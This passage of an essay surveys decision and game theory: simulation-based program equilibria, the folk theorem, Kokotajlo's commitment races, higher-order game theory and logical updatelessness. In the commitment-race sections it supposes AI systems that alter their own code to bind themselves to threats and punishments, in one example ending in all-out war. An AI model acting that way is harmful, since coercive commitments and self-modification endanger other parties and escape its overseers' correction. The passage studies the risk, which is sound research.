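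A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. Against a program that always defects, the grounded FairBot averages 1 − ε instead of 1, and the defector averages 1 + 4ε. Tit-for-tat also loses a little in its first round against a constant defector. When ε is at its limit of 1/3, two copies need only three programs per chain on average.

Different programs can cooperate too, which partly answers dranorter's worry that two agents might imagine incompatible histories. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded program, because it either copies FairBot's move or cooperates without simulating it. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would therefore make both programs cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

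PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, also requires a proof that the other program defects against one that always defects, so that it can exploit unconditional cooperators. The grounded FairBot defects against such a program only with probability 1 − ε. So a PrudentBot that requires this probability to be at least 95 per cent will defect against a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, while one that requires only 90 per cent will cooperate. The program that cooperates only with exact copies does not reach mutual cooperation with any of the others.

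### More players and longer memories

With three players, each program has two others to run. If it runs both with probability 1 − ε, each program starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so for small ε new programs start faster than old ones stop. When ε is 0.1, the computation finishes only one time in nine. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent instead does not always work.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a three-player game in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Players 2 and 3 each either give 3 to everyone, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or fine one of them 3, which goes to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give, everyone gets 6. If only player 2 takes the 8, it gets 11. A fine reduces that to 8, and if player 3 also stops giving, player 2 gets 5, so deterring it takes both other players. If player 1 simulates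 only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is the culprit or is punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so it doesn't know whom to fine.

Their solution requires a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count is the number of earlier rounds. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program then proceeds as follows:

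1. Two numbers come before 0.04, so there are two earlier rounds.
2. It runs every program, including its own, on the list from 0.04 onwards. These programs find no earlier rounds and make their opening moves.
3. It runs every program on the list from 0.35 onwards. These find one earlier round, work out the opening moves for themselves, and respond.
4. It now has the full history of both rounds and chooses its own move.

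Each simulated program gets a shorter list than the program that called it, so the simulations always stop. A program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it can't determine that it is a simulation. Strategies with longer memories also become possible, such as repeating one's own last move if the other player cooperated and changing it if the other defected. Oesterheld's original program can't follow this rule, because it has access only to the other's last move.

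Cooper and colleagues prove that, with the shared list, simulation can support any payoffs the players can reach together that give each player more than the others could hold them down to. Without the list, their programs still support more outcomes than Oesterheld's did. But Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without the list, no program in a broad class that relies on simulation can support everything that programs comparing source code can. This limit does not apply to games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the three-player example. They leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared random numbers.

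Players can also share one simulator. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider agents who watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each simulation has a small chance of failing, which prevents an endless regress. Kovařík and colleagues show that, for any number of players, this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with a discount on later rounds. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as a way to get the same effect without a central simulator.

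In all these models the programs know each other's code exactly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) instead gives a program only a belief about its opponent's program. The worked example shows how accurate that belief might need to be for the programs to cooperate. Suppose the grounded FairBot runs the right program with probability r and otherwise runs one that always cooperates. It then copies a defection with probability r(1 − ε) instead of 1 − ε, so cooperation requires r(1 − ε) to be at least 2/3. With ε = 0.1, FairBot must run the right program at least 74 per cent of the time.

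### Paying to simulate

In the duopoly, a small fee for running the rival's program protected firm B. But when a lack of trust prevents a deal, simulation can help both sides even if there is a fee for it.

Suppose an investor can give $10 to a trustee, and any money given triples. The trustee has already submitted a program that will either return $15 or keep everything. If the investor can't check the program, the trustee does best to submit one that keeps the money, so the investor gives nothing.

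The investor can now pay $1 to run the program before deciding. In equilibrium the investor will not always check, because every trustee would then be honest and the check would waste $1. In one equilibrium, 90 per cent of trustees submit the honest program, and the investor checks half the time and otherwise hands over the money without checking. The investor averages $3.50 and the trustee $15, and neither can gain by changing strategy. If the check were free, the investor would always check, the trustee would always be honest, and the investor would earn $5.

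The game still has an equilibrium with no deal. If the trustee is sure to keep the money, the investor has no reason to pay to confirm this, and if the investor is sure to refuse, the trustee gains nothing by being honest.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result about repeated games the folk theorem, because many of them knew it before anyone published it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. According to the theorem, if players care enough about later rounds, any payoffs they can reach together that give each player more than their minimax payoff are the average payoffs of some equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz proved a similar theorem for program games in 2004, using programs that compare source code.

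The theorem explains why cooperation is possible, but it also allows many other outcomes. For example, two players could cooperate in one round out of every twenty and defect in the rest, averaging 1.10 each, with the threat of permanent defection if either skips the cooperative round. When the chance of another round is at least 97 per cent, neither can gain by departing from this. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, if a pair of moves is an equilibrium of the ordinary game, the programs that always make those moves are also an equilibrium of the program game. So if both players submit "always defect", each gets 1 and neither can do better by switching alone.

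Simulation can even create equilibria that are worse for everyone than the original one. In the duopoly, each firm earns 16 when neither can see the other's output. Suppose both submit a program that does the following:

1. With probability 0.05, produce 5.5 units.
2. Otherwise run the other firm's program. Produce 5.5 units if it does, and if it doesn't, flood the market with 12 units, which drives the price to zero.

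Both firms then produce 5.5 units, the price is 1, and each earns 5.50. A firm that cut its output to 3.25 would earn 10.56 if its rival didn't react, but the rival would react 95 per cent of the time, and the firm would then earn nothing. Neither firm can gain by submitting a different program, though both would earn nearly three times as much if simulation were impossible.

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that recursive joint simulation might in theory make things worse in this way. They expect it to help in practice, because each player would have to delegate its choice to a compatible agent and would do so only if it expected to gain. This argument is reasonable for a device that needs everyone's consent, but it doesn't cover a player like Weak in the demand game, whom Strong can simulate without asking.

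Demski described the overall effect as turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. One example is a game in which each player must choose between the grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 and a program that always defects.

| | Other submits grounded FairBot | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
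| **Submit grounded FairBot** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

The game now has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Choosing between them is easy here, because the grounded FairBot is the better choice for any player who thinks the other is at least 6 per cent likely to submit it too.

The choice is harder when players prefer different equilibria. If A cooperates three times in four while B always cooperates, A averages 3.5 and B averages 2.25. Both averages are above 1, so the theorem allows this outcome and the same outcome with the roles reversed. If each player's program is written to enforce the equilibrium that favours that player, each will treat the other's play as a breach, and both may end up near 1. The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium to aim for, and a longer game or a better simulator doesn't either.

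### Learning a single game by playing many

*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, by Yoav Shoham and colleagues, discusses a difficulty with having players learn to choose well through repeated play. Demski cites the paper in his essay on logical time. Researchers often have learning programs play the same game many times and check whether they reach an equilibrium of the single game, but players in a repeated game have no reason to treat each round as the only one. Each move also teaches the other player something, so a good learner should choose moves partly for what they teach. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to state how a player should learn and teach at the same time.

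Adding another level of repetition doesn't remove the difficulty. One could reset the players' memories after each long game and have them learn the best strategy for long games, but they can learn from earlier long games only if they remember them, and then they are still playing one longer game.

Demski applied the same criticism to logical inductors. Agents that use them roughly converge to correlated equilibria, and the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. These agents learn from many near-copies of their game, but each considers only the payoff of its current decision. As a result, they do worse even on that decision than agents that treat the near-copies as earlier rounds.

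Demski concluded that players need to learn something, even if only by computation, to know which equilibrium they are in. That is awkward for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its policy before taking such results into account. Two updateless agents may each choose a sensible policy with no way to know that their policies fit together. Demski admitted that the argument was far from a proof.

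### Do imagined games count as experience?

In 2019 Demski debated the role of imagined examples with Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents. Kosoy judges an agent by its regret, the gap between what it earns and what it could have earned with the best strategy. Bounds on regret describe how quickly an agent learns from a sequence of experiences. Kosoy held that a decision problem without such a sequence may be a poor starting point or make no sense at all. An agent that has never encountered chess, for example, cannot know the rules.

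Demski agreed that an agent needs ordinary experience to learn the rules. Once it knows them, it should be able to become a good player by finding relevant examples in its own reasoning before its first real game, without a designer arranging thousands of games for it. He adopted the researcher Jack Gallagher's condition that we may judge how well an agent learns by placing its problem in a sequence of similar problems only if the agent does not need to know what the sequence is.

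The mugging with a digit of pi shows what the condition rules out. To decide whether to pay, the agent needs to know how often Omega rewards people like it. A decision rule that Demski had designed estimates this by averaging over the earlier problems in its training sequence, and the agent pays if Omega paid out often enough in those. But the difficult part is deciding which past problems resemble the present one, and whoever chose the sequence has already done that.

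Kosoy proposed a way for thought to count as experience without formal logic. In what she called Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. It assumes from the start that these runs give consistent answers, and it chooses which are worth the time. For example, a few observations may show that some part of the world behaves like a short program that takes too long to run. In its spare time, the agent may discover that a longer but faster program gives the same results. It can then act well using the faster program, which it would have needed far more observations to learn directly. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

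She also suggested a program game much like Oesterheld's. Both programs run at once, each must always have an answer ready, and the game stops at a random moment. A program can start with "cooperate" as its answer, simulate the other program, and copy that program's answers as they appear. If the game is likely to last long enough, two such programs are in equilibrium.

Demski and Kosoy both accepted that agents who know each other's code are in something like a repeated game, and that computation can supply useful examples. They disagreed about the role of logic. Demski thought that an agent could test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and so learn to judge harder programs it cannot run, which would sometimes help it deal with the outside world. Kosoy saw merit in this but did not think that studying it required formal logic. She would repeatedly pair learning agents for one-shot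 games and show each the other's code, so that they could learn to reason about code. She saw no natural model in which logic helps an agent act well, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong.

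## The race to commit first, from 2019

An updateless agent does well against a player who learns its policy and then makes the best reply. In Chicken, it can commit to going straight, and the other driver will learn this and swerve. It can also commit to never swerving for a driver who makes the same commitment. Two updateless drivers cannot both have this advantage. Demski examined their case in June 2019 in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*.

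### Deciding on the least information

Demski's updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. The option does no harm in itself, because its early choice can be a policy of waiting and deciding later. But the agent also wants to know how everyone else would respond to each policy, so it can choose the one that gets the most favorable responses.

Suppose A and B both want to commit first. Each has to work out how the other would respond to each policy it might choose. If A discovers along the way that B has already settled on a policy, A can only respond to it, and B has moved first. Each can reduce this danger by settling its own policy sooner, after working out less about the other, so both end up choosing with very little information.

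The race also makes the decision harder. To get ahead of a rival who is choosing a policy, an agent may try to choose how it will respond to policies, which is a more complicated choice. But it has less time to make that choice, which must also be simple enough for others to foresee.

Demski compared the agents' position with the "veil of ignorance" in moral philosophy, behind which people agree on rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. An updateless agent steps behind its own veil when it sets aside what it has learned. It can coordinate its acts in different situations because it judges them all by the same starting beliefs, but another agent has its own starting beliefs. People's beliefs usually match fairly well because they have long learned from the same world, but the agents set that learning aside. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) likewise argues that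 agents with different starting beliefs may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate.

One reader of Demski's essay concluded that no agent can be the best player of every game, because what is best depends on the other players. In Chicken, for example, a driver who always goes straight scores 3 against anyone who swerves and 0 against a copy of itself.

### Responses to responses

Two posts from 2021 tried to set out the levels on which players can choose. The first, *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, published in July under the name Diffractor, starts with plain moves and builds upwards. The last column of the table counts the possible strategies in Chicken if nobody randomises.

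| Level | What the player responds to | What the player chooses | Strategies in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A move | 2 |
| 1 | The other's move | A move | 4 |
| 2 | The other's way of reacting to moves | A move | 16 |
| 3 | The other's level-2 strategy | A way of reacting to moves | About 4.3 billion |

A level-1 driver makes the best reply to the other driver's move. A level-2 driver predicts this and throws out the steering wheel. A level-3 player chooses a way of reacting that gives a level-2 player a reason to behave well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a level-3 player can commit to copying the level-2 player's move, and the level-2 player will then cooperate.

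Players at level 3 can also make threats. Diffractor adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a nuclear strike that is by far the worst outcome for both players. Against someone who gives in to threats, a level-3 player can commit to defecting if the other cooperates and launching the strike if the other defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the victim cooperates and gets 0 while the bully gets 5. A level-4 player foresees that only those who give in will face such threats, so it chooses a policy of not giving in. Diffractor says that people thinking about game theory reach this level quite naturally.

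When one player is exactly one level above the other, their strategies determine a pair of moves. A level-2 driver chooses a move based on how the level-1 driver reacts, and the level-1 driver then reacts to that move. Players on the same level have no such order. Two level-2 drivers who each assume the other is a level-1 driver both go straight and get 0. A driver designed to find the other's level and play one above it will never finish if it meets a copy of itself. With three players, the difficulty remains even if one is above the other two, because those two are on the same level.

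An older idea of Kosoy's, the metathreat hierarchy, allows for players on the same level. Each player's strategy gives a randomised response to the other's strategy one level down. The players respond to each other repeatedly, and the long-run frequencies of the results determine what they do on the lower level. This repeats at each level down to the moves themselves. For example, suppose two drivers in Chicken keep making the best reply to each other's last move, but each slips one time in a hundred. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each driver averages a payoff of 1.5 and they crash one time in four. Diffractor says fairly little else is known about the hierarchy.

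The second post, *My take on higher-order game theory*, which Nisan published in November 2021, develops Kosoy's idea and observes that Chicken turns into a commitment race beyond the second order. It also shows how much a player may gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma by being one order above the other. The higher player commits to cooperating with 51 per cent of the probability with which the other cooperates. If the other cooperates with probability q, the payoffs used here give it

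1 + 1.04q − 0.51q²,

which keeps rising until q is 1. The other player therefore always cooperates and gets 1.53, while the committed player gets 3.98. But if both players make this commitment, each must cooperate with 51 per cent of the other's probability, and the only probability that satisfies both conditions is zero. Both defect and get 1.

Both posts are drafts by their own account. Nisan had yet to work out the mathematics that would make the scheme rigorous.

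### Kokotajlo's argument

In August 2019, Kokotajlo argued that the race is not peculiar to updateless agents. *The Commitment Races problem* is about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent does not care how its present options came about, even if somebody's past malice produced them. The argument can be set out in steps:

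1. A consequentialist will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, so consequentialists are cowards too.
3. Reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check. A child who gives up lunch money to a bully can expect more demands, so refusing may pay. But reputation can count for too little when the stakes are high enough.
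4. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control one that commits later, whether they are playing Chicken, dividing something or settling on one of several equilibria.
5. Each agent thus gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.
6. If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and neither can withdraw.

"First" in step 4 refers to what each agent has learned. Each agent has its own timeline of learning about others and making choices, and at each point it yields to the commitments it knows of by then. In the demand game, Weak committed first in this sense, although it wrote down its demand after Strong had run the simulation.

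Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, because the agent fixes its response to every situation using the beliefs it holds at that moment. In a later comment, Kokotajlo described what these commitments may include. If the agent believes that others will simulate it and yield, its policy will include demands on them, with punishments for refusal. If it believes that others have already committed to demands, its policy will include giving in. An agent that has thought very little may therefore commit to making threats, or to giving in to them, based on poor guesses about who else exists.

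Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit early was greatest in acausal bargaining, in which agents don't communicate but each works out what the others would do. An agent can't bluff, because the others may be following its reasoning, and any further thinking may lead it to discover another agent's commitment that it would give in to. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless himself, and he wrote that he was glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

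Parfit had described a similar contest in 1984, among people who cannot deceive one another and never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them can gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, because the others will believe the threats and yield. The others can defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, whom it is pointless to threaten. In one example, a threat-fulfiller with a bomb enslaves the only other person on an island. The slave gains freedom by becoming a threat-ignorer, which works only because the bully had not already threatened to disregard such a change. The bully later forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that particular threat.

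### Illustration: commit now or think first

Kokotajlo gives no payoffs for his race, but the payoffs used earlier for Chicken fit it. Suppose two agents must each either commit now or think first, without knowing which the other will do. An agent that thinks first will discover any commitment the other has made and give way to it.

| | Other thinks first | Other commits now |
|---|---|---|
| **Think first** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
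| **Commit now** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

As with the two drivers, in one equilibrium each agent commits half the time, so both commit a quarter of the time, and each averages 1.5. If both thought first, each would get 2, but an agent that expected the other to think would commit at once to get 3. Crawford's bargainers, who also try to bind themselves at the risk of deadlock, have the same incentive to commit.

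Agents commit less often when a collision is worse. If both get −8 when they collide, then in equilibrium each commits one time in ten, they collide one time in a hundred, and each averages 1.9. These figures depend on each agent correctly estimating how likely the other is to commit, which is hard before thinking. If both put that chance at 5 per cent, committing seems to be worth 2.45 and thinking 1.95, so both commit and each gets −8.

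Kokotajlo compares the situation with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. If a pot of $4 doubles with every pass and whoever ends the game takes three quarters of it, then after five passes the pot is $128 and even the smaller share is $32. But a player who passes gets only half of the current pot if the other ends the game next turn, so each would rather take three quarters now. If both reason this way, the first player ends the game immediately with $3 and the other gets $1. Agents in a commitment race would likewise all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the others.

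### Illustration: two ideas of a fair share

Even agents that commit only to resist bullying can come into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

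For example, suppose A and B must divide 100 units and get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is the number of units it receives, and B's is the square root of the number it receives. Let x be A's share.

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two utilities, x × √(100 − x). The product is largest when A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the highest utility it could have had. A's highest is 100 and B's is 10, so x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. The answer is 61.8 for A and 38.2 for B, which gives each of them 61.8 per cent of its maximum.

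The two solutions follow from lists of plausible requirements that differ in only one item. Nash requires that the result stay the same when divisions the players would not have chosen are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead require that a player not end up worse off when the available outcomes improve for that player. Each requirement has defenders, so an agent could adopt either solution without making a reasoning mistake.

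Suppose A has committed to demanding its Nash share, 66.7, and B its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 38.2. These demands add up to 104.9, and each regards the other's as bullying. They disagree about less than 5 units, but if neither can back down they lose all 100. Any division that gave A between 61.8 and 66.7 would have left both far better off.

The conflict depends on which agent commits to which principle. If A had committed to taking 61.8 and B to taking 33.3, their demands would have totalled 95.1, with some units left over. If both had valued the units the same way, both solutions would have given them 50 each. The demands conflict when the bargainers value the units differently and each adopts the standard that favours it. The example doesn't require them to do that, though a bargainer may well find that standard more convincing.

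### Objections and Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo first considers the objection that capable agents would not be so stupid, since even we can see this outcome coming. He answers that agents are under pressure to learn more before doing anything drastic, but also to commit before others do. The second pressure makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. When they commit, they may be less wise than we are in some of the ways that matter, however wise they later become.

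Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems could bind themselves to something as drastic as Grim Trigger by altering their own code, and others might find it easier to verify that they had. People are at most what the philosopher David Gauthier called translucent, meaning that others can do better than guess at their intentions but can never be certain of them. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not believe they live among powerful rivals who would exploit weakness, in which case reputation would not restrain them. Brutal threats also do occur among people, especially where no authority prevents them.

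The third objection is that an agent persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" will also be persuaded by many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so will be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection also depends on early commitment being a blunder, but in the illustration an agent gets 3 instead of 2 by committing when the other agent thinks.

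One reader doubted that bargaining position matters much, since a victim will concede only as much as the threatened harm is worth avoiding, and raw power determines how great that harm can be. Kokotajlo accepted that power is probably more useful than bargaining position, but thought that agents able to bind themselves might still race to do so, and that as a group they would take more risk than is good for them. Another reader suggested adding exceptions to commitments, so that an agent need not act on mistaken beliefs. Kokotajlo answered that thinking of the right exceptions can take a very long time, during which the agent may discover a rival that will carry out its threats regardless. A cowardly agent would then add an exception for that rival.

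Yudkowsky made the more basic objection that commitment races happen only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If he considers an even split of $10 fair and the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, however early they committed to the demand.

Kokotajlo agreed that this defeats the bully, but said he had limited his claim to consequentialists for that reason, since a consequentialist would not turn down $4 to deter a demand already made. He was not confident that AI systems would reason like Yudkowsky, because standard accounts of rationality tell an agent to make the best reply. Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer about one game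 into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have.

The answer also depends on the two sides sharing an idea of fairness. Another commenter pointed out that a rival that thinks $6 is its fair share can use the same reasoning to punish people for insisting on $5. In Yudkowsky's example, such a rival gets no deal about one time in six. Each side then tries to change the other's standard, and neither has an obvious reason to adapt.

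Kokotajlo was nevertheless fairly optimistic. Harsh commitments are worthwhile only if enough other agents yield to them. Suppose an agent can bind itself to demand either $8 or $5 of $10, that a fraction f of the others will accept any demand, and that the rest refuse anything above $5. Demanding $8 then earns more on average only if f is above 62.5 per cent. Kokotajlo thought evolution or culture would give many agents defences against such demands, much as people's anger at a wrong works like a commitment to seek revenge. An agent that expects to meet many agents with these defences has less reason to join the race. But racing to commit would leave it little time to improve its early estimate of f.

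### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) challenged the idea that agents have to commit quickly. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the essay, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the other agents and reads their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for them to simulate. Neither deadline is close, so capable agents have time to choose sensible commitments.

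The essay grants that both sides may then make demands that overlap, but argues that the damage need not be large. Suppose each of two agents commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie, and to the following punishments:

- It destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent.
- It destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51.

The first punishment leaves each agent with 49. That is 2 points short of 51, so each destroys another point of the other's share, which increases the shortfall and leads to further punishment. The process settles when each has 47, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. Each agent ends up with 3 points less than an even split would have given it.

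The second punishment is meant to deter greed. With only the first, an agent could safely commit to demanding 70 per cent. It would get 70 against a rival that demanded 30, and 49 against a rival that demanded 51, which is the most it could have got by demanding less. With both punishments, demands of 70 and 51 leave the greedy agent with 28 and the other with 9.

Under these rules each side ends up below its demand by twice the overlap. In the earlier illustration, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky demands overlap by about 4.9, so A would end up with about 57 units and B with 28.5. They would destroy about 14.6 units, which is much better than losing all 100. Losses are heavier when the overlap is large, and two agents that each demand 60 would end up with 20 apiece. So the essay relies on superintelligent agents making compatible guesses about what the other will think fair. *Updatelessness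 doesn't solve most problems* had already questioned this. It likens updateless agents with different beliefs to bargainers with different notions of fairness, and its author had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on compatible notions.

Defenders of the race can reply with the "$9 rock", a player so simple that everyone must take its demand as given. If turning oneself into a rock wins, agents have a reason to do it quickly. The 2025 essay answers that a real rock is too stupid to matter, and that an agent that makes itself into one cannot rely on others to notice in time, because they may refuse to look until they have made their own commitments.

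A commenter on the essay gave a different answer, close to Yudkowsky's. Refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to create the rock, even though the rock itself can no longer respond. Hiding the rock's origin doesn't help for long, because if unfair bargainers secretly made most of the rocks that turn up in bargaining, other players will come to suspect and refuse them all.

Within four days of posting, the essay's author had withdrawn much of the claim. On 13 April the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other party accurately while working out what to commit to. On 16 April the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became one before learning of the exception. This would save the agent from some damaging fights without encouraging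 anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes those who knew about it. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit early and in ignorance win, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thought that the punishment rules might keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

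## Choosing not to compute a fact, from 2019

An agent in a commitment race forgoes some thinking in order to commit early, but only part of that thinking is dangerous. Working out what a rival will demand may give the rival leverage over the agent, but learning more mathematics or physics does not. The agent could therefore avoid predicting the rival's demand and keep reasoning about everything else.

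### Leaving the rivals for later

In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo suggested to Dai that an agent could make one cautious commitment near the start. It would keep running the logical inductor but not think much yet about what potentially exploitative agents might do. This was meant to avoid both stopping the inductor too early and running it for too long. He later added that an agent could put off the details of bargaining until it had studied commitment races in general and adopted strategies with good properties. He thought things might mostly work out if agents did this before they learned too much about one another.

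In policy selection, f sets a single cut-off for every fact. Kokotajlo's tactic sorts facts by subject instead, so the agent can learn a great deal about the world before it learns anything about its rivals. But the subjects overlap, so a general study of game theory can reveal what a particular rival will do. For example, when running firm A's program cost 0.10, firm B could predict A's output from the payoffs alone. An agent cannot direct a logical inductor to some questions and away from others, so it would need a different kind of reasoner to follow the tactic exactly. The agent may also accidentally learn what it chose not to compute, the same risk that weakened the solution proposed in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*.

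Another reader of Kokotajlo's post described a similar tactic for Chicken. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot see the other throw out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo replied that the other driver can still see the blindfold, and that wearing one is itself like a commitment to act on whatever one believed beforehand. The drivers then race to be known as the one who isn't looking. If each thinks the other is unlikely to wear a blindfold, both may put one on, go straight and crash.

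### Looking without reacting

An agent might instead do the computation and refuse to act on the result, an idea Dai called logical updatelessness. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he wrote that even if you prove that your opponent won't swerve, perhaps you shouldn't treat this as a fixed fact when you choose your own move.

If an agent can do this, it seems to have no reason to avoid any computation. Suppose that without computing a certain fact it would take act a. If it does compute the fact, it can follow any policy q that gives an act for each possible result, and one such policy is to take act a whatever the result. Let V(q) be the expected payoff of having policy q, according to the agent's beliefs before the computation and including the way others respond to q. Then

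max over q of V(q) ≥ V(always take act a).

The agent can always do what it would have done without computing the fact, so its earlier beliefs imply no expected loss from computing it. This is Good's theorem applied to policies instead of acts.

In comments on Martín Soto's February 2024 essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He saw updatelessness as reacting to news as one's past self would have wanted, even when another act would be better in the situation that arises, rather than as refusing to learn things. The one exception he allowed was a perverse agent that punishes the updateless agent just for having learned something. He thought the punisher should lose by doing this, since otherwise its behaviour would not be perverse.

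Philosophers of choice over time distinguish a resolute chooser, which makes a plan and keeps to it, from a sophisticated chooser, which predicts what it will do at each later point and plans around that. A resolute Strong can simulate Weak, see a demand for $9 and still write $5. A sophisticated Strong knows that it would write $1 after seeing that demand, so it does better not to run the simulation, provided Weak can tell that it hasn't. Kokotajlo's tactic of avoiding the computation therefore suits an agent that cannot rely on itself to stand firm. Dai observed in the same discussion that a sophisticated chooser would change itself if it could. For example, before the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging, it would want to become an agent that pays.

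### Can others exploit an agent for thinking more?

A 2019 exchange tested the argument on an actual algorithm. A comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* had warned that other agents might exploit flaws in any decision theory, and suggested putting a very large amount of computation into philosophy before anything else. Another commenter replied that other agents cannot exploit us for thinking more.

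The commenter's example was Chicken against a "madman" who never swerves. UDT swerves, since crashing is worse. But a clever opponent might expect this and turn himself into a madman. UDT's decision then affects both the result on the road and the reasoning that led the opponent to become one. If UDT would crash into such a person, he has no reason to become a madman, so the situation never arises.

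Dai answered that this requires logical updatelessness, which UDT lacks and which nobody knows how to achieve in general. He added that thinking more can harm an agent even if nobody exploits it, because the agent may become too hard to predict and so lose a chance to cooperate with or exploit someone.

The commenter then wrote down a rule in which the agent finds the highest payoff it can prove each act guarantees, and takes the act with the best guarantee. With these payoffs, swerving guarantees 1, and going straight guarantees 3 if the agent can prove that the other driver will swerve. The agent therefore swerves unless it can prove that the other will. Two copies both swerve and get 2 each, because a proof that they swerve would make them go straight, contradicting the proof.

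Dai objected that a human could go straight against this agent even if the agent had vastly more computing power. The agent would find no proof that the human was going to swerve, so it would swerve and get 1. The commenter accepted this result but attributed it to the human's assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which lets the human predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself. A human who didn't assume this would have to swerve, in case the agent falsely proved that they would.

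Stronger axioms also made up for less computing time in the proof version of Agent Simulates Predictor. The commenter's rule does not deter anyone from becoming a madman, since someone following it gives way to a person who has decided on reflection to go straight. Deterring people from becoming madmen would require something Dai said nobody knows how to do.

### What the argument assumes

The inequality assumes that others know the agent's policy and respond to it. In the demand game, suppose Strong has decided to write $5 whatever the simulation shows, but Weak believes this only with probability r. Demanding $9 is then worth 9 × (1 − r) to Weak, and demanding $5 is worth 5. If r is below about 44 per cent, Weak will demand $9 and Strong will get nothing, which is worse than the $1 it would have got by giving way. The same calculation applies if Strong decides not to look and writes $5,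 since Weak may suspect that it will look after all. If Weak can read Strong's program, it may be easier to check that the program contains no simulation than to check how it would use one. If Weak can't read the program, it has little reason to believe either promise.

The agent must also know in advance which facts to ignore, and Soto's objection to adding levels to policy selection applies here too. A rule for choosing those facts may choose badly unless it takes all the facts into account, but doing so already lets rivals influence the agent.

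Kokotajlo considered giving an agent a test for whether it is being exploited, which it would apply to every situation it imagines. The agent could then think about its rivals but refuse any act that failed the test. He noted that rivals might find forms of exploitation that the test missed, and that a clumsy test might block good deals. He was not very worried about rivals who could search for loopholes by simulating the agent in detail, because the agent would probably be in trouble against them anyway.

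Another commenter objected that potential exploiters may also have committed early and may carry out their threats even when the agent refuses. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen. Nobody would have exploited the agent, since the other side would gain nothing, but the agent would still be very unhappy.

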